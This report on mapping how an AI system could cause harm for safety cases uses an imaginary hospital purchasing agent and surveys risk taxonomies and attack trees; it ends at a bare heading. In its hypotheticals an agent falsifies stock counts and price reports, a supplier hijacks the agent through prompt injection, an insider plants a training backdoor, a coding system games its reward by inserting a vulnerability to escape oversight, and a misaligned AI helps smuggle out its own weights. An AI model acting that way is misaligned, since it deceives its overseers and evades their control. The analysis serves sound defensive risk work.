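# Mapping how an AI system could cause harm, and justifying that the map is comprehensive

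## What a harm pathway is and what a map of pathways is for

A harm pathway is a chain of events that leads from an AI system operating in a particular setting to a harm. A full description of a pathway gives the actor, the steps and the conditions each step needs. A map is the set of pathways that analysts list for one deployment, with their reasons for including some and excluding others. Organisations draw up maps before deployment to decide what to test, what to guard against and whether to go ahead.

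Engineers in the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries made lists of this kind long before anyone made them for AI. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) began research on "safety cases" for AI, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes what a safety case for the most capable general-purpose systems might contain. Any such argument depends at some point on a list of things that could go wrong, which raises the question of whether the list leaves out anything important.

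### An example: the purchasing agent

An imaginary group of twelve hospitals uses an AI agent to buy its supplies. An agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can act as well as answer questions. This one reads emails from suppliers, searches the web, queries the hospitals' stock database and keeps notes between tasks. It places orders of up to £20,000 without approval, and two staff oversee it.

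An affordance is something the deployment lets the agent do, such as read an email or place an order. The deployment context is broader and includes, for this particular use, the model, its tools and permissions, its users, its safeguards, and the hospitals and suppliers around it. The same model behind a public chat window would have a different context and different pathways.

One pathway for the purchasing agent is a case of misuse, meaning that a person intends the harm and uses the AI system to bring it about:

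1. An employee in the purchasing office secretly owns part of a company that sells surgical gloves. This step needs only a gap in the group's register of staff interests.
2. The employee instructs the agent to prefer that company for gloves at all twelve hospitals. The employee's account must have the authority to set preferences, with no second person to confirm them.
3. The agent orders about £9,000 of gloves a month for each hospital, at a third above the market price. For this to happen the agent has to put a stated preference ahead of a lower price, and each order has to fall under the £20,000 limit.
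4. The two overseers see ordinary quantities of an ordinary product and let the orders stand. They have no comparison with market prices in front of them.
5. After a year the group has spent £1,296,000 on gloves and overpaid by £324,000, part of which reaches the employee as profit.

Another is a case of autonomous action, in which the system does something harmful that no user, operator or attacker intended (some real cases fit both descriptions, or neither):

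1. A supplier writes that its infusion sets, the tubing that joins a drip to a pump, will arrive three weeks late. The agent misreads the email and records in its notes that the supplier has stopped making them. Nobody checks the notes.
2. Some days later the agent starts a new task, reads the note and orders a cheaper set from another firm for all twelve hospitals. The notes have to persist between tasks, each order has to fall under the limit, and the agent must have no record of which pumps each hospital uses.
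3. The overseers see a necessary item at a good price. They check cost and delivery dates, and not whether the item fits.
4. The new sets arrive, and the stock database counts them together with the old ones. The agent therefore finds full shelves and orders nothing more.
5. At four hospitals the new sets do not fit the pumps. The old sets run out over a weekend, before anyone on the wards has opened a new box.
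6. Patients wait for drugs that they need through a pump, and some come to serious harm. This last step needs a weekend on which no nearby hospital can lend sets in time.

Writing down the conditions is useful because each marks a place where a safeguard could break the chain. Requiring a second person to confirm every preferred supplier would stop the glove fraud at step 2. A nurse who tried one of the new sets on a pump the day they arrived would stop the other chain before the old stock ran out.

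### Capabilities and risk categories

A capability is something a model can do, such as write malware. It becomes part of a pathway only when someone specifies who would use it, with what access, against whom, and what stands in the way. The purchasing agent's model may well be able to write malware, but without a tool for running code, that ability may cause no harm in the hospitals. The infusion-set pathway, however, requires only a misread email.

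AI developers tend to use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, to decide how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that these thresholds mainly show that a harm is possible and often neglect the context that makes it likely or unlikely. Safeguards are then harder to justify because they are not tied to a concrete scenario. There is still a reasonable case for thresholds. Buhl and colleagues regard it as virtually impossible to assess every scenario individually when anyone can use a general-purpose model for anything, and if a model lacks a capability, every pathway that depends on that capability is closed. But someone has to identify those pathways, and Buhl and colleagues name system failure in high-risk settings and the diffuse effects of widespread use as risks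 that capabilities do not capture well.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites two accidents with ordinary software that show how little ability a system may need to cause severe harm.

That 2026 paper is an outside review of Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. According to the reviewers, the important factors were access to a privileged operational route and the failure of ordinary controls. No AI model was involved in either accident, so they are evidence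 of what a pathway can look like, but not of how often an AI system would follow one.

A risk category such as "cyber" is vaguer still. It groups pathways by subject, and listing it doesn't show that anyone has looked for the pathways inside it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines risk modelling as working out step-by-step causal pathways to harm. It therefore gave only partial credit to a company that had promised to determine whether a system could cause harm "in special use cases", and scored that company 4% for risk modelling overall. Categories also leave gaps between them. DeepMind's safety framework has thresholds for misuse, for machine-learning research and for misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend), and the outside reviewers pointed out that a combination of misuse and misalignment falls under none of the three.

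### "Hazard" and "threat model" in two fields

Safety engineers and AI researchers use some of the same words differently. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) starts from the definitions in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide on safety. The guide defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. ISO 31000, a general management standard, instead defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. The Guide 51 definition is more useful for a map of harms because it counts only harm, so money saved on gloves can't offset an injury to a patient.

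Engineers who use STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding how systems with many interacting parts become unsafe, give "hazard" a more specific meaning. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines it as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when the system's surroundings are at their worst. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) contrasts this with the traditional idea of a hazard as a source of harm that typically arises when a component fails. In the infusion-set pathway very little fails, since the notes, the ordering tool and the database all work as designed after one misread email. The hazard in the STPA sense is the state in which a hospital has fewer usable sets than its patients need and none on order. Someone following Guide 51 might instead list the ill-fitting tubing or the agent's authority to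 order substitutes.

The meaning of "harm" varies in the same way. According to Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers count physical and environmental harm and, increasingly, some psychological harm. STPA analysts speak of losses, which in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) include property damage and mission failure. Under the safety engineers' narrower definition, the hospitals' map would not include the glove fraud.

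Feakins and colleagues suggest that AI researchers use "threat model" to mean roughly what Guide 51 calls a hazardous event. The two terms match only loosely, because a threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what means and to what end. In the glove fraud, that is the employee with a hidden stake and the authority to set preferences. The overpriced order is the hazardous event, and the pathway is the whole chain from the employee to the loss of money. Feakins and colleagues' two examples of hazardous events are deceptive alignment (a model only appears to share its developers' aims) and capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These are a disposition and an ability, not events in the ordinary sense. If a vendor tells a hospital that the threat modelling is finished, the hospital would do well to ask whether the vendor has listed threats,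 events, whole pathways, or a model's dispositions and abilities.

### Where the map enters a safety case

AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. It takes this definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. Feakins and colleagues write that the UK nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments, evidence and scope. A safety case must explain why its test results are sufficient, not just present them, and readers are entitled to assume the system is unsafe until that explanation convinces them.

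Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a frontier model. Its objective is that the model should have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The first item of evidence is a risk identification report, which includes the method used, a taxonomy of risks and an outside check. The map of pathways belongs in this report, and the evaluations and trial attacks listed later depend on the map for their targets.

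The dependence is easy to see in numbers. Suppose that the hospital group will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that the agent's purchasing seriously injures a patient. Let L₁ to Lₙ be the listed pathways to such an injury, and let U stand for all the pathways to it that nobody listed. Then:

P(injury) ≤ P(L₁) + … + P(Lₙ) + P(U)

If tests and safeguards keep the total probability for the listed pathways to 4 in 10,000, the argument works only if there is some reason to believe that P(U) is no more than 6 in 10,000. The tests give little reason to believe this, because people choose tests for the pathways they have thought of. If nobody has listed the infusion-set pathway, nobody will test for it by giving the agent a notice of delay and checking its notes a week later. Some safeguards catch pathways that nobody foresaw, as the £20,000 limit might, but that is luck unless someone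 can explain why the safeguards should catch them.

Similarly, AISI argues that failed trial attacks on a system are reassuring only if there are positive grounds for thinking the search for attacks was reliable. The same holds for a search for pathways. Mylius goes further and says a high level of assurance is impossible without a systematic method of finding hazards. His single worked analysis of one scenario is too little evidence for that claim, though it identified causes that an unstructured discussion could miss. Current practice is some way from his standard, since most organisations, according to Ziosi and colleagues, do not systematically list misuse scenarios at all.

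Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. Safety engineers expect a named "risk owner" either to accept it or to spend more on reducing it. The owner can only do this knowingly for pathways on the map, so an unlisted pathway adds residual risk that nobody has accepted. This is one way a safety case can give false assurance. Critics have complained about false assurance for years, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the problem, along with the scarcity of evidence that safety cases work.

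Outsiders can use a map too. The reviewers of DeepMind's case drew up their own pathways to judge how much rigour to demand, to test whether the developer's theory of severe harm covered everything plausible, and to find the systems whose failure could matter.

### Complete and comprehensive maps

A map is complete if it includes every pathway within its scope. It is comprehensive if the pathways it omits would not, alone or together, change the decision it is used for. The hospitals' map could leave out the chance that the agent buys the wrong colour of folder and still be comprehensive. It would not be comprehensive if it left out the infusion sets and knowing of that pathway would have led the group to forbid the agent to substitute medical items. With the figures above, a map can miss any number of pathways to injury and still be good enough for the decision, provided that together they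 add less than 6 in 10,000.

Comprehensiveness is the more modest claim and usually the one worth defending. Defending it is difficult because it requires some knowledge of pathways that nobody has written down.

Both claims mean something only once the analysts have fixed four things. For the purchasing agent they might read as follows:

| What the claim must state | The purchasing agent | A change that calls for a new look |
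|---|---|---|
| System | The model, its notes, email, web search, stock database and ordering tool | The vendor replaces the model with a newer one |
| Setting | Twelve hospitals, two overseers, a £20,000 limit | The limit rises to £100,000 |
| Severity | Serious injury to a patient, or a loss above £100,000 | The group decides to count smaller losses |
| Period | One year from the first order | The year ends |

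*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* shows the problems caused by leaving these vague. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also included its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail. DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Neither of the purchasing agent's two pathways would belong on the map under that threshold. AISI lists how to word a safety case's top-level claim as an open problem in the field.

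The period matters because a map relies on facts that change. DeepMind's reviewers worried that the developer was working to add some of the abilities whose absence the argument relied on. Buhl and colleagues propose that a safety case state how long it is valid and which changes require a new one. AISI adds that new pathways emerge and that the non-AI parts of a pathway can become easier.

The STPA handbook, in an extract that Eclipse reproduces, advises analysts to document any losses they have deliberately left out. Readers can then distinguish a harm the analysts chose to exclude from one they didn't think of.

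## Misuse, autonomous action, and cases that are both or neither

The glove fraud and the infusion-set failure involve the same agent, ordering tool and two overseers, but they differ in whether anyone intended the harm. The fraud is misuse because an employee wanted the overpriced gloves, while the infusion-set failure is autonomous action because nobody wanted a hospital to run out.

Analysts separate the two mainly because they call for different safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives this reason for grouping risks by which actor has bad intent. The paper sets out Google DeepMind's approach to future systems that match highly skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks. To prevent misuse, it proposes keeping dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them, for example by vetting users and training the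 model to refuse harmful requests. For a model with harmful aims of its own, it proposes better supervision during training and, in case that fails, limits on what the model can access. A hospital group that vetted every employee might stop some frauds, but it would do nothing about the infusion sets.

### Two questions about intention

Both categories depend on what people intended. It also helps to ask whether the agent pursued a harmful end, meaning that it worked towards a result it had the information to recognise as harmful or as unwanted by the hospitals. The agent needs no malice or feelings for this. The two questions give four combinations:

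| | The agent pursues a harmful end | The agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A person intends the harm** | The employee with a stake in the glove company marks down every report that mentions glove prices. To get better marks, the agent starts reporting false ones. | The employee names the glove company as the preferred supplier. The agent follows the instruction and has no sign that it is part of a fraud. |
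| **No person intends the harm** | A manager demands that no hospital show a shortage. The agent raises the stock counts in the database. | The agent misreads an email about a delay and orders infusion sets that don't fit the pumps. |

Misuse is in the top row and autonomous action is in the bottom row, so a single harmful act can't be both. A pathway can include both because it contains many acts. In the top-left example, the employee wants the overseers not to notice the price, but never asks for a false figure or expects one. The false report is an autonomous action inside a fraud, so the whole pathway involves both misuse and autonomous action.

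Shah and colleagues use four areas instead of two. Misuse keeps roughly the same meaning. Misalignment means that a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, while a mistake means that it causes harm without knowing that it will. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems where no single one is at fault. The false stock counts would be misalignment, and the infusion sets would be a mistake. The table above has no separate cell for structural risks because its questions concern one person and one agent.

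### Five hard cases

Suppose a supplier emails text disguised as an instruction from the purchasing office, and the agent obeys by sending that supplier all its glove orders. Security researchers call this prompt injection. This is misuse because the supplier intends the harm and uses the agent to cause it, even though the supplier has no account and the employee who asked the agent to read the email is innocent.

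Shah and colleagues word their definition of misuse in two ways, and the hijacked agent fits only one of them easily. In one version, a human deliberately uses the system to cause harm, which describes the supplier well. The other version refers to a user, and a supplier who sends an email is hardly a user. On that wording, the case looks more like a mistake, since the agent did not know that harm would follow and the user did not ask for it. But Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to control mistakes because no adversary is involved, whereas the supplier is an adversary who can keep changing the email.

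A hidden behaviour planted by an insider is harder to classify. An engineer at the vendor adds training examples that teach the model to choose a certain distributor whenever it bids, whatever the price. The engineer leaves, and a year later the agent starts overpaying. This is misuse, because a person intended the harm and altered the system to cause it. It is also misalignment as Shah and colleagues define it, because they count bad training data among the causes. A search of the hospitals' logs for suspicious instructions would find nothing, since nobody at the hospitals gave any.

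This case also shows a gap in their definitions, which treat both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent. If the vendor's directors had ordered the engineer to plant the behaviour, the harm would match the developer's intent and so count as neither. If misuse requires only that some person intends the harm, it would count as misuse whether that person was an engineer or a director.

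In the next case, the manager demands that no hospital show a shortage at the end of the month. The group has recently let the agent correct stock counts, which it could previously only read. On the last day two hospitals have run out of saline, and the agent raises their recorded counts. This is autonomous action because nobody intended it. The agent also had the information to recognise the new counts as false, since it had read the true ones a few minutes earlier.

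Shah and colleagues describe a similar failure, specification gaming, in which a system does well on a flawed measure without doing what its designers wanted. In their example, developers reward a coding system for the number of its changes that go live. It learns to aim for that number instead of good code, and eventually slips in a vulnerability that lets it release code without oversight. The developers built that flawed measure into the system, whereas the hospital manager made the demand long after training. The vendor could blame the manager's instruction and the hospitals could blame the model. Each would be partly right, because a better instruction would have prevented the false counts, and so would a model that refused to falsify records whatever the instruction. The map should list both the flawed instruction and the model's willingness to falsify records.

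The manager's intent may also be hard to classify as present or absent. Suppose last month's figures looked too good and the manager decided not to ask why. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of AI risks to whole societies, has a category called "willful indifference" for creators who allow harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. The manager hardly intended a shortage of saline, but if the analysts write only "no human intent", they may rely on the manager to act on a warning that the manager would prefer to ignore.

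Even a plain mistake can be hard to distinguish from misalignment. Shah and colleagues define what a system knows very broadly, to include any factor in the model or its training that the system could in principle predict, even if the model can't put it into words and researchers could detect it only by training a "probe", which reads the model's internal activity. They contrast this with factors in the outside world, as when a system tells a joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. The infusion-set pathway may contain both kinds of factor. The agent had no record of which pumps each hospital used, which is a gap in what people told it. But if the model regularly takes "late" to mean "discontinued", that tendency lies within the model, and under the broad definition the misreading looks more like misalignment. A hospital group can't practically settle this by probing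 a vendor's model, but it can compare the agent's notes with the original emails, which would catch the false note in either case.

Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes from their paper because they think severe harm is significantly less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. They say military uses and research that produces a dangerous technology may be exceptions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues instead that mundane unreliability could cause severe harm, and the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures give that view some support. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as severe. Shah and colleagues mean incidents that significantly harm humanity, while the reviewers' threshold includes a loss of $1 billion. The hospitals are concerned with serious injury to a single patient, so they have no reason to exclude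 mistakes.

In the last case, five hospital groups each use an AI purchasing agent to buy saline from the same distributor, which can supply 6,000 bags a week. Each group normally orders 1,000. After news of a possible delay, each agent orders 1,500, which is a sensible reserve for one group. The orders total 7,500, and the distributor fills them as they arrive, so the first four groups receive 1,500 bags each and the fifth receives none. If one of the first four agents had ordered only 1,000, the fifth group would still have received only 500. The shortage is not misuse, because nobody intended it, and it does not fit autonomous action either, because no agent did anything harmful on its own.

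This looks like a structural risk, but Shah and colleagues' definitions do not clearly include it. One definition covers harms that could not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour or one system. The distributor could have prevented this shortage on its own by sending each group 1,200 bags. The other requires the cause to extend over so long a period that people have plenty of time to counteract it, whereas five agents can place their orders within a minute. Critch and Russell give a real example of a fast interaction, the "flash crash" of 2010. Trading algorithms from many companies together took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage.

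### Three published divisions

Shah and colleagues write that their four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, so an awkward case does not refute them. Critch and Russell make a stronger claim. They present a decision tree that is meant to cover every harm that AI causes on the scale of a society, and they organise it by who is accountable for creating the technology:

1. Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
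2. Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Do they intend it to harm anyone? If not, type 4, willful indifference.
5. Are they mainly state actors? If not, type 5, criminal weaponization. If they are, type 6, state weaponization.

All five questions are about creators, which makes ordinary misuse hard to classify. Under type 5, Critch and Russell mention delivery drones repurposed to carry explosives. The drones' makers intended no harm, so on a strict reading of the tree this case belongs under one of types 2 to 4, unless the person who repurposes the drones counts as a new creator.

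Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) extracted 1,725 descriptions of risks from 74 documents by others for *The AI Risk Repository*, a project based at MIT. They used three causal factors to label the descriptions that gave enough detail. The entity that causes the risk can be a human, an AI or "other". The intent can be intentional (the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal), unintentional or "other". The timing can be before deployment, after deployment or "other". Each risk gets exactly one label per factor, which allows 27 combinations.

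The next table shows where the hard cases fall under each of the three divisions, without Critch and Russell's restriction to whole societies and with the vendor counted as the creator. Some of the placements are debatable.

| Case | Shah and colleagues | Critch and Russell | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacked by an email | Misuse, or a mistake if only users can misuse | Type 3, or 4 if the vendor knew of the danger | Human or other, intentional, after deployment |
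| Behaviour planted by an insider | Misuse and misalignment | Type 5 if the engineer counts as the creator, otherwise 3 | Human, intentional, before deployment or other |
| False counts after a careless target | Misalignment | Type 3, or 4 if the vendor knew | AI, intentional for the false count but perhaps not for the empty shelf, after deployment |
| Misread email | Mistake, perhaps misalignment | Type 3, or 4 if the vendor knew | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
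| Five agents and one distributor | Structural risk, or none of the four | Type 1 if different vendors built the agents, 3 if one vendor built them all | AI, unintentional, after deployment |

Critch and Russell's tree puts most of these cases under type 3, because the vendor meant well each time. That might suit a regulator who wants to know which company to approach, but it does little to help the hospitals choose a safeguard. Their type 1 does prompt analysts to think about harm without a single creator. Slattery and colleagues' labels don't separate the misread email from the five agents, although a hospital would address the first by checking notes and the second by talking to the distributor. Shah and colleagues' areas are the most useful of the three for choosing safeguards, but their boundaries also cause the most trouble.

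The divisions also draw the boundaries in different places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliability and loss of control, so the false stock counts and the misread email would both fall in that category. Two vendors who each report that they have "covered malfunctions" or "covered misalignment" may have looked for different things.

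Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of the risks they labelled to AI systems, 38% to humans and 21% to "other" (figures rounded). These percentages reflect what authors chose to write about, so they are not evidence of how often each kind of harm happens. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning a risk to a human or an AI simplifies cases in which the two interact. They have not formally tested whether people using their labels independently would agree on how to classify a new risk.

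### Divisions that are exhaustive by logic

Critch and Russell's tree is exhaustive if each of its questions has a definite answer. At every step, a harm either has the property in question or lacks it, so it always ends up under some type. They take the principle from fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure and divide up the circumstances that could lead to it. The same logic works for any property. Critch and Russell point out that one could classify harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which would put a shortage of infusion sets on the 7th in one group and a shortage on the 8th in the other. The two groups would cover every possible shortage but wouldn't help anyone work out how a shortage might happen.

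The hospitals' numbers show the same limit. Their safety argument needed the total probability of injury from unlisted pathways, P(U), to be no more than 6 in 10,000 per year. Suppose the analysts divide the unlisted pathways into those that involve misuse, Uₘ, and those that do not, Uₙ. Then:

P(U) ≤ P(Uₘ) + P(Uₙ)

They now have two unknown probabilities where they had one, and the division has given them no reason to think that either is small.

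A vendor can't show that its map is complete just by dividing harms into misuse and everything else and saying that its staff have analysed both groups. Every harm falls into one of the two groups by definition, even for an AI system that nobody has examined, so the vendor would have to explain how its staff searched within each group. "Not misuse" is an especially poor guide to such a search, because it covers everything from a misread email to five agents competing for saline.

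A category called "other" makes a list exhaustive in much the same way. Slattery and colleagues label each risk by the entity that causes it, and they use "other" both for risks that arise from the interaction of people and AI and for risks whose source was ambiguous or unstated. A carefully described pathway involving both a dishonest employee and a model that falsifies reports would get the same label as a vague sentence that doesn't identify a cause.

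Exhaustive divisions can still be useful. Critch and Russell accept that a taxonomy is worth having only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. They regard type 1 as a hedge against gaps in the other five types, all of which assume a unified group of creators, and they criticise an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy for a similar assumption. The phrase "diffusion of responsibility" does not specify a pathway to harm, but Critch and Russell describe one in which employers use a free algorithm to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of the rejected applicants turn to theft, the police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, and each arrest makes the next prediction worse. Because this story has actors, steps and conditions, someone could test it or look for a way to interrupt the sequence.

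A division also helps if a safeguard applies to everything on one side of it. The hospitals can divide harmful orders at £20,000, because a person has to approve every order above that amount, whoever intended it and whatever the agent was pursuing. The analysts would still need to assess how good those approvals are, but they can spend most of their time on the smaller orders.

### Pathways that combine categories

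If a vendor gives each category to a separate team, both teams may miss a pathway that combines two categories. This could happen with the employee who marks down reports that mention glove prices. The vendor's misuse team asks the agent to help with a fraud, and the agent refuses. The alignment team gives the agent honest reviewers and ordinary targets, and the agent reports truthfully. Both teams record a pass, but neither has tested how a model that seeks good marks behaves when its reviewer is dishonest but never asks for anything it would refuse.

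Many safeguards against misuse rely on the model to refuse, and many safeguards against misalignment rely on people to notice what the model has done. In the glove case, the person is corrupt and the model is falsifying its reports, so neither can be relied on to stop the other, even if teams communicate well.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* identifies a gap of this kind in DeepMind's safety framework, which has no category for combined misuse and misalignment. The framework also omits mistakes and structural risks, although Shah and colleagues, writing for the same company, had named both. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind's safety case was meant to cover a person who misuses a model that is also scheming. They worked largely from published documents, so their finding concerns what DeepMind has put in writing, and the company may deal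 with some of these risks elsewhere.

Shah and colleagues describe a combined case, in which a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company. They expect safeguards against each component to still help, and they leave safeguards designed for combinations to future work. That expectation is reasonable when either safeguard could prevent the harm on its own. For example, strict limits on copying the weights might stop both the model and its accomplice. The expectation is less reassuring when one safeguard depends on the other, as in the glove case.

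Categories can also combine over time. The reviewers describe "precursor pathways", in which a model now in use weakens an organisation's defences and a later model exploits the weakness. The first model might do this deliberately, or staff might come to rely on it too much. Something similar could happen at the hospitals with a single model. After a year of accurate orders, the two overseers stop opening most of them. Then the supplier's email arrives and the agent obeys it. Nobody intended the overseers to stop checking, but a criminal intended the agent to obey the email, so an analyst who considers only misuse may assume that the overseers are still reading the orders. The hospitals could avoid this mistake by recording for each step who intended what and what information the agent had, instead of giving the whole pathway one label.

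A safeguard against one category of harm may also make another category worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that many current techniques for aligning AI with people's goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that alignment need not do so in principle. Their argument concerns future AI systems with general intelligence, but a small version of the problem could arise with the purchasing agent. If the vendor trains it to follow the wishes of staff more faithfully, it may stop altering stock counts that a manager would want to be accurate, but it may also become less likely to question an employee who wants it to buy overpriced gloves.

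## Listing the ways people could misuse a system

Every case of misuse involves a person who wants something, so analysts can start from what people might want from the hospitals and work back to how the purchasing agent could help them get it. The procedure below combines steps from several published methods, most of which concern attacks on computer systems.

### The procedure

The analysts begin by choosing an outcome to prevent. It should be specific enough that it either happens or doesn't, such as "a hospital payment reaches a fraudster" rather than "fraud". Catalogues of AI risk help only a little with this because their categories are too broad. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports that the taxonomy behind *The AI Risk Repository* has 24 subdomains, three of which concern malicious actors and misuse. The outcome also needs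 a severity threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that xAI, for example, defines catastrophic malicious use as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The hospitals' map covers losses above £100,000, so the analysts add up small payments to the same fraudster.

Next they list the actors, with their skills and resources. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) ranks seven kinds of attacker, from a non-technical novice with up to $1,000 and several weeks to a well-resourced state that may spend $1 billion over several years. Ranking by skill can mislead a hospital, though it suits attacks from outside. The paper's example of a novice is a disgruntled worker. If that worker is in the purchasing office, they can name a preferred supplier in a minute, whereas a foreign intelligence service would have to break in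 first. The hospitals' list should therefore record each actor's authority as well as skill and money.

The analysts then list the ways each actor can access the system. An employee has an account, a supplier can send email, anyone can publish a web page that the agent might read, and an engineer at the vendor can alter the model. It also helps to go through everything the agent reads and ask who can write to it. If the agent reads the stock database but nobody on the list of actors can change it, the analysts have probably forgotten someone.

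They then break the attempt into steps. For each step, they ask what the agent adds beyond what the person could have done without it, which is called the uplift. Finally, they record what would stop each step. The table shows this analysis for an outsider who poses as one of the hospitals' real suppliers.

| Step | What the agent adds | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A false notice of new bank details arrives | Nothing, since the outsider could write to the finance office directly | A filter for unfamiliar senders |
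| The agent passes the notice to the finance office as genuine | Credibility, if staff trust the agent more than a stranger | A rule that the agent never forwards bank details |
| The finance office changes the supplier's record | Nothing | A call to the supplier on a number already on file |
| The next payment goes to the new account | Perhaps speed, if the agent orders often | A delay before the first payment to a new account |

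Only the second row shows much uplift. Without that column, the analysts might blame the agent for a fraud that finance offices have faced for years, or miss the one step the agent makes easier.

### Attack trees

A table works for a single pathway, but most outcomes have several, and they often share steps. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularised a way of drawing these pathways in one diagram, building on earlier "threat trees". The attacker's goal goes at the top, with the ways of achieving it below. The analyst divides these further until the parts are simple enough to assess. The attacker needs only one of the branches below an OR gate, but all of those below an AND gate.

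Schneier's example is opening a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or exploit a faulty installation. Any one of these is enough, so the goal is an OR gate. One way to learn the combination is to overhear it, which is an AND gate because the attacker must be listening and the owner must say it aloud. The analyst marks each item at the bottom of the tree as possible or impossible, then works upwards to find whether the goal is possible. The analyst can work out the cost of an attack in a similar way, giving each OR gate the cost of its cheapest branch and each AND gate the sum of its branches.

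The costs show how much a safeguard helps once attackers adapt to it. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If better pay raises the bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack still costs only $60,000, because the attacker switches to another method, presumably threats.

### A tree for a fraudulent payment

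For the hospitals, the goal is that a payment reaches a fraudster. The letters mark the basic events, which the analysts don't divide further.

- A hospital payment reaches a fraudster (OR)
  - A real supplier's payment goes to the wrong account (AND)
    - C: nobody independently checks changes to the supplier records
    - False bank details get into the records (OR)
      - E: a dishonest employee can edit the records
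      - An outsider's notice gets through (AND)
        - M: the notice reaches the agent
        - R: the agent passes it on as genuine
  - The hospitals pay a sham company (AND)
    - The company gets onto the supplier list (OR)
      - S: it passes the checks on new suppliers
      - A dishonest employee adds it unnoticed (AND): E and C
    - O: the agent orders from it
    - D: the finance office pays without proof of delivery

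With ∧ for AND, ∨ for OR and G for the goal, the tree becomes a Boolean formula, which is true when the fraud is possible:

G = [C ∧ (E ∨ (M ∧ R))] ∨ [(S ∨ (E ∧ C)) ∧ O ∧ D]

Multiplying out the brackets gives four alternatives:

G = (C ∧ E) ∨ (C ∧ M ∧ R) ∨ (S ∧ O ∧ D) ∨ (C ∧ E ∧ O ∧ D)

The last alternative contains C and E, which are sufficient on their own. A dishonest employee who can edit the records unnoticed can redirect a real supplier's payment without needing a sham company. Deleting that alternative leaves {C, E}, {C, M, R} and {S, O, D}. Engineers call these minimal cut sets because each is sufficient for the harm and contains no unnecessary events.

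Event C is in two of the three sets, so a reliable check on changes to the records would block both. Requiring proof of delivery before payment would block the third. The set {C, E} doesn't involve the agent, so the hospitals had this problem before they bought the agent. That set belongs in the baseline from which the analysts measure uplift.

The tree omits the glove fraud from the start of this report. The glove company is genuine, the gloves arrive and nobody alters the supplier records. The dishonest employee would still profit even if every event in the formula were false. To repair the tree, the analysts need to add a branch in which an employee with a hidden stake sets a preference (P) and nobody compares prices with the market (L), which adds the set {P, L}. The algebra finds every minimal set in the tree the analysts drew, but it can't reveal a branch they left out.

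Someone might reply that the original tree was correct, because a "fraudster" is a person who takes money and supplies nothing. Mantel and Probst (2019) argue that an attacker's goal can have several sensible criteria of success, as the fraudster's does here. The analysts need to write down which criterion they are using, or two readers may disagree about whether the same tree has a gap.

To find missing branches, Schneier advises giving the tree to someone else, adding what they think of and repeating, possibly over several months. He admits that there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack and says that people get better with time. This is sensible, but a hospital following it would have no way to know when to stop.

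### A safety case built on a list of attackers

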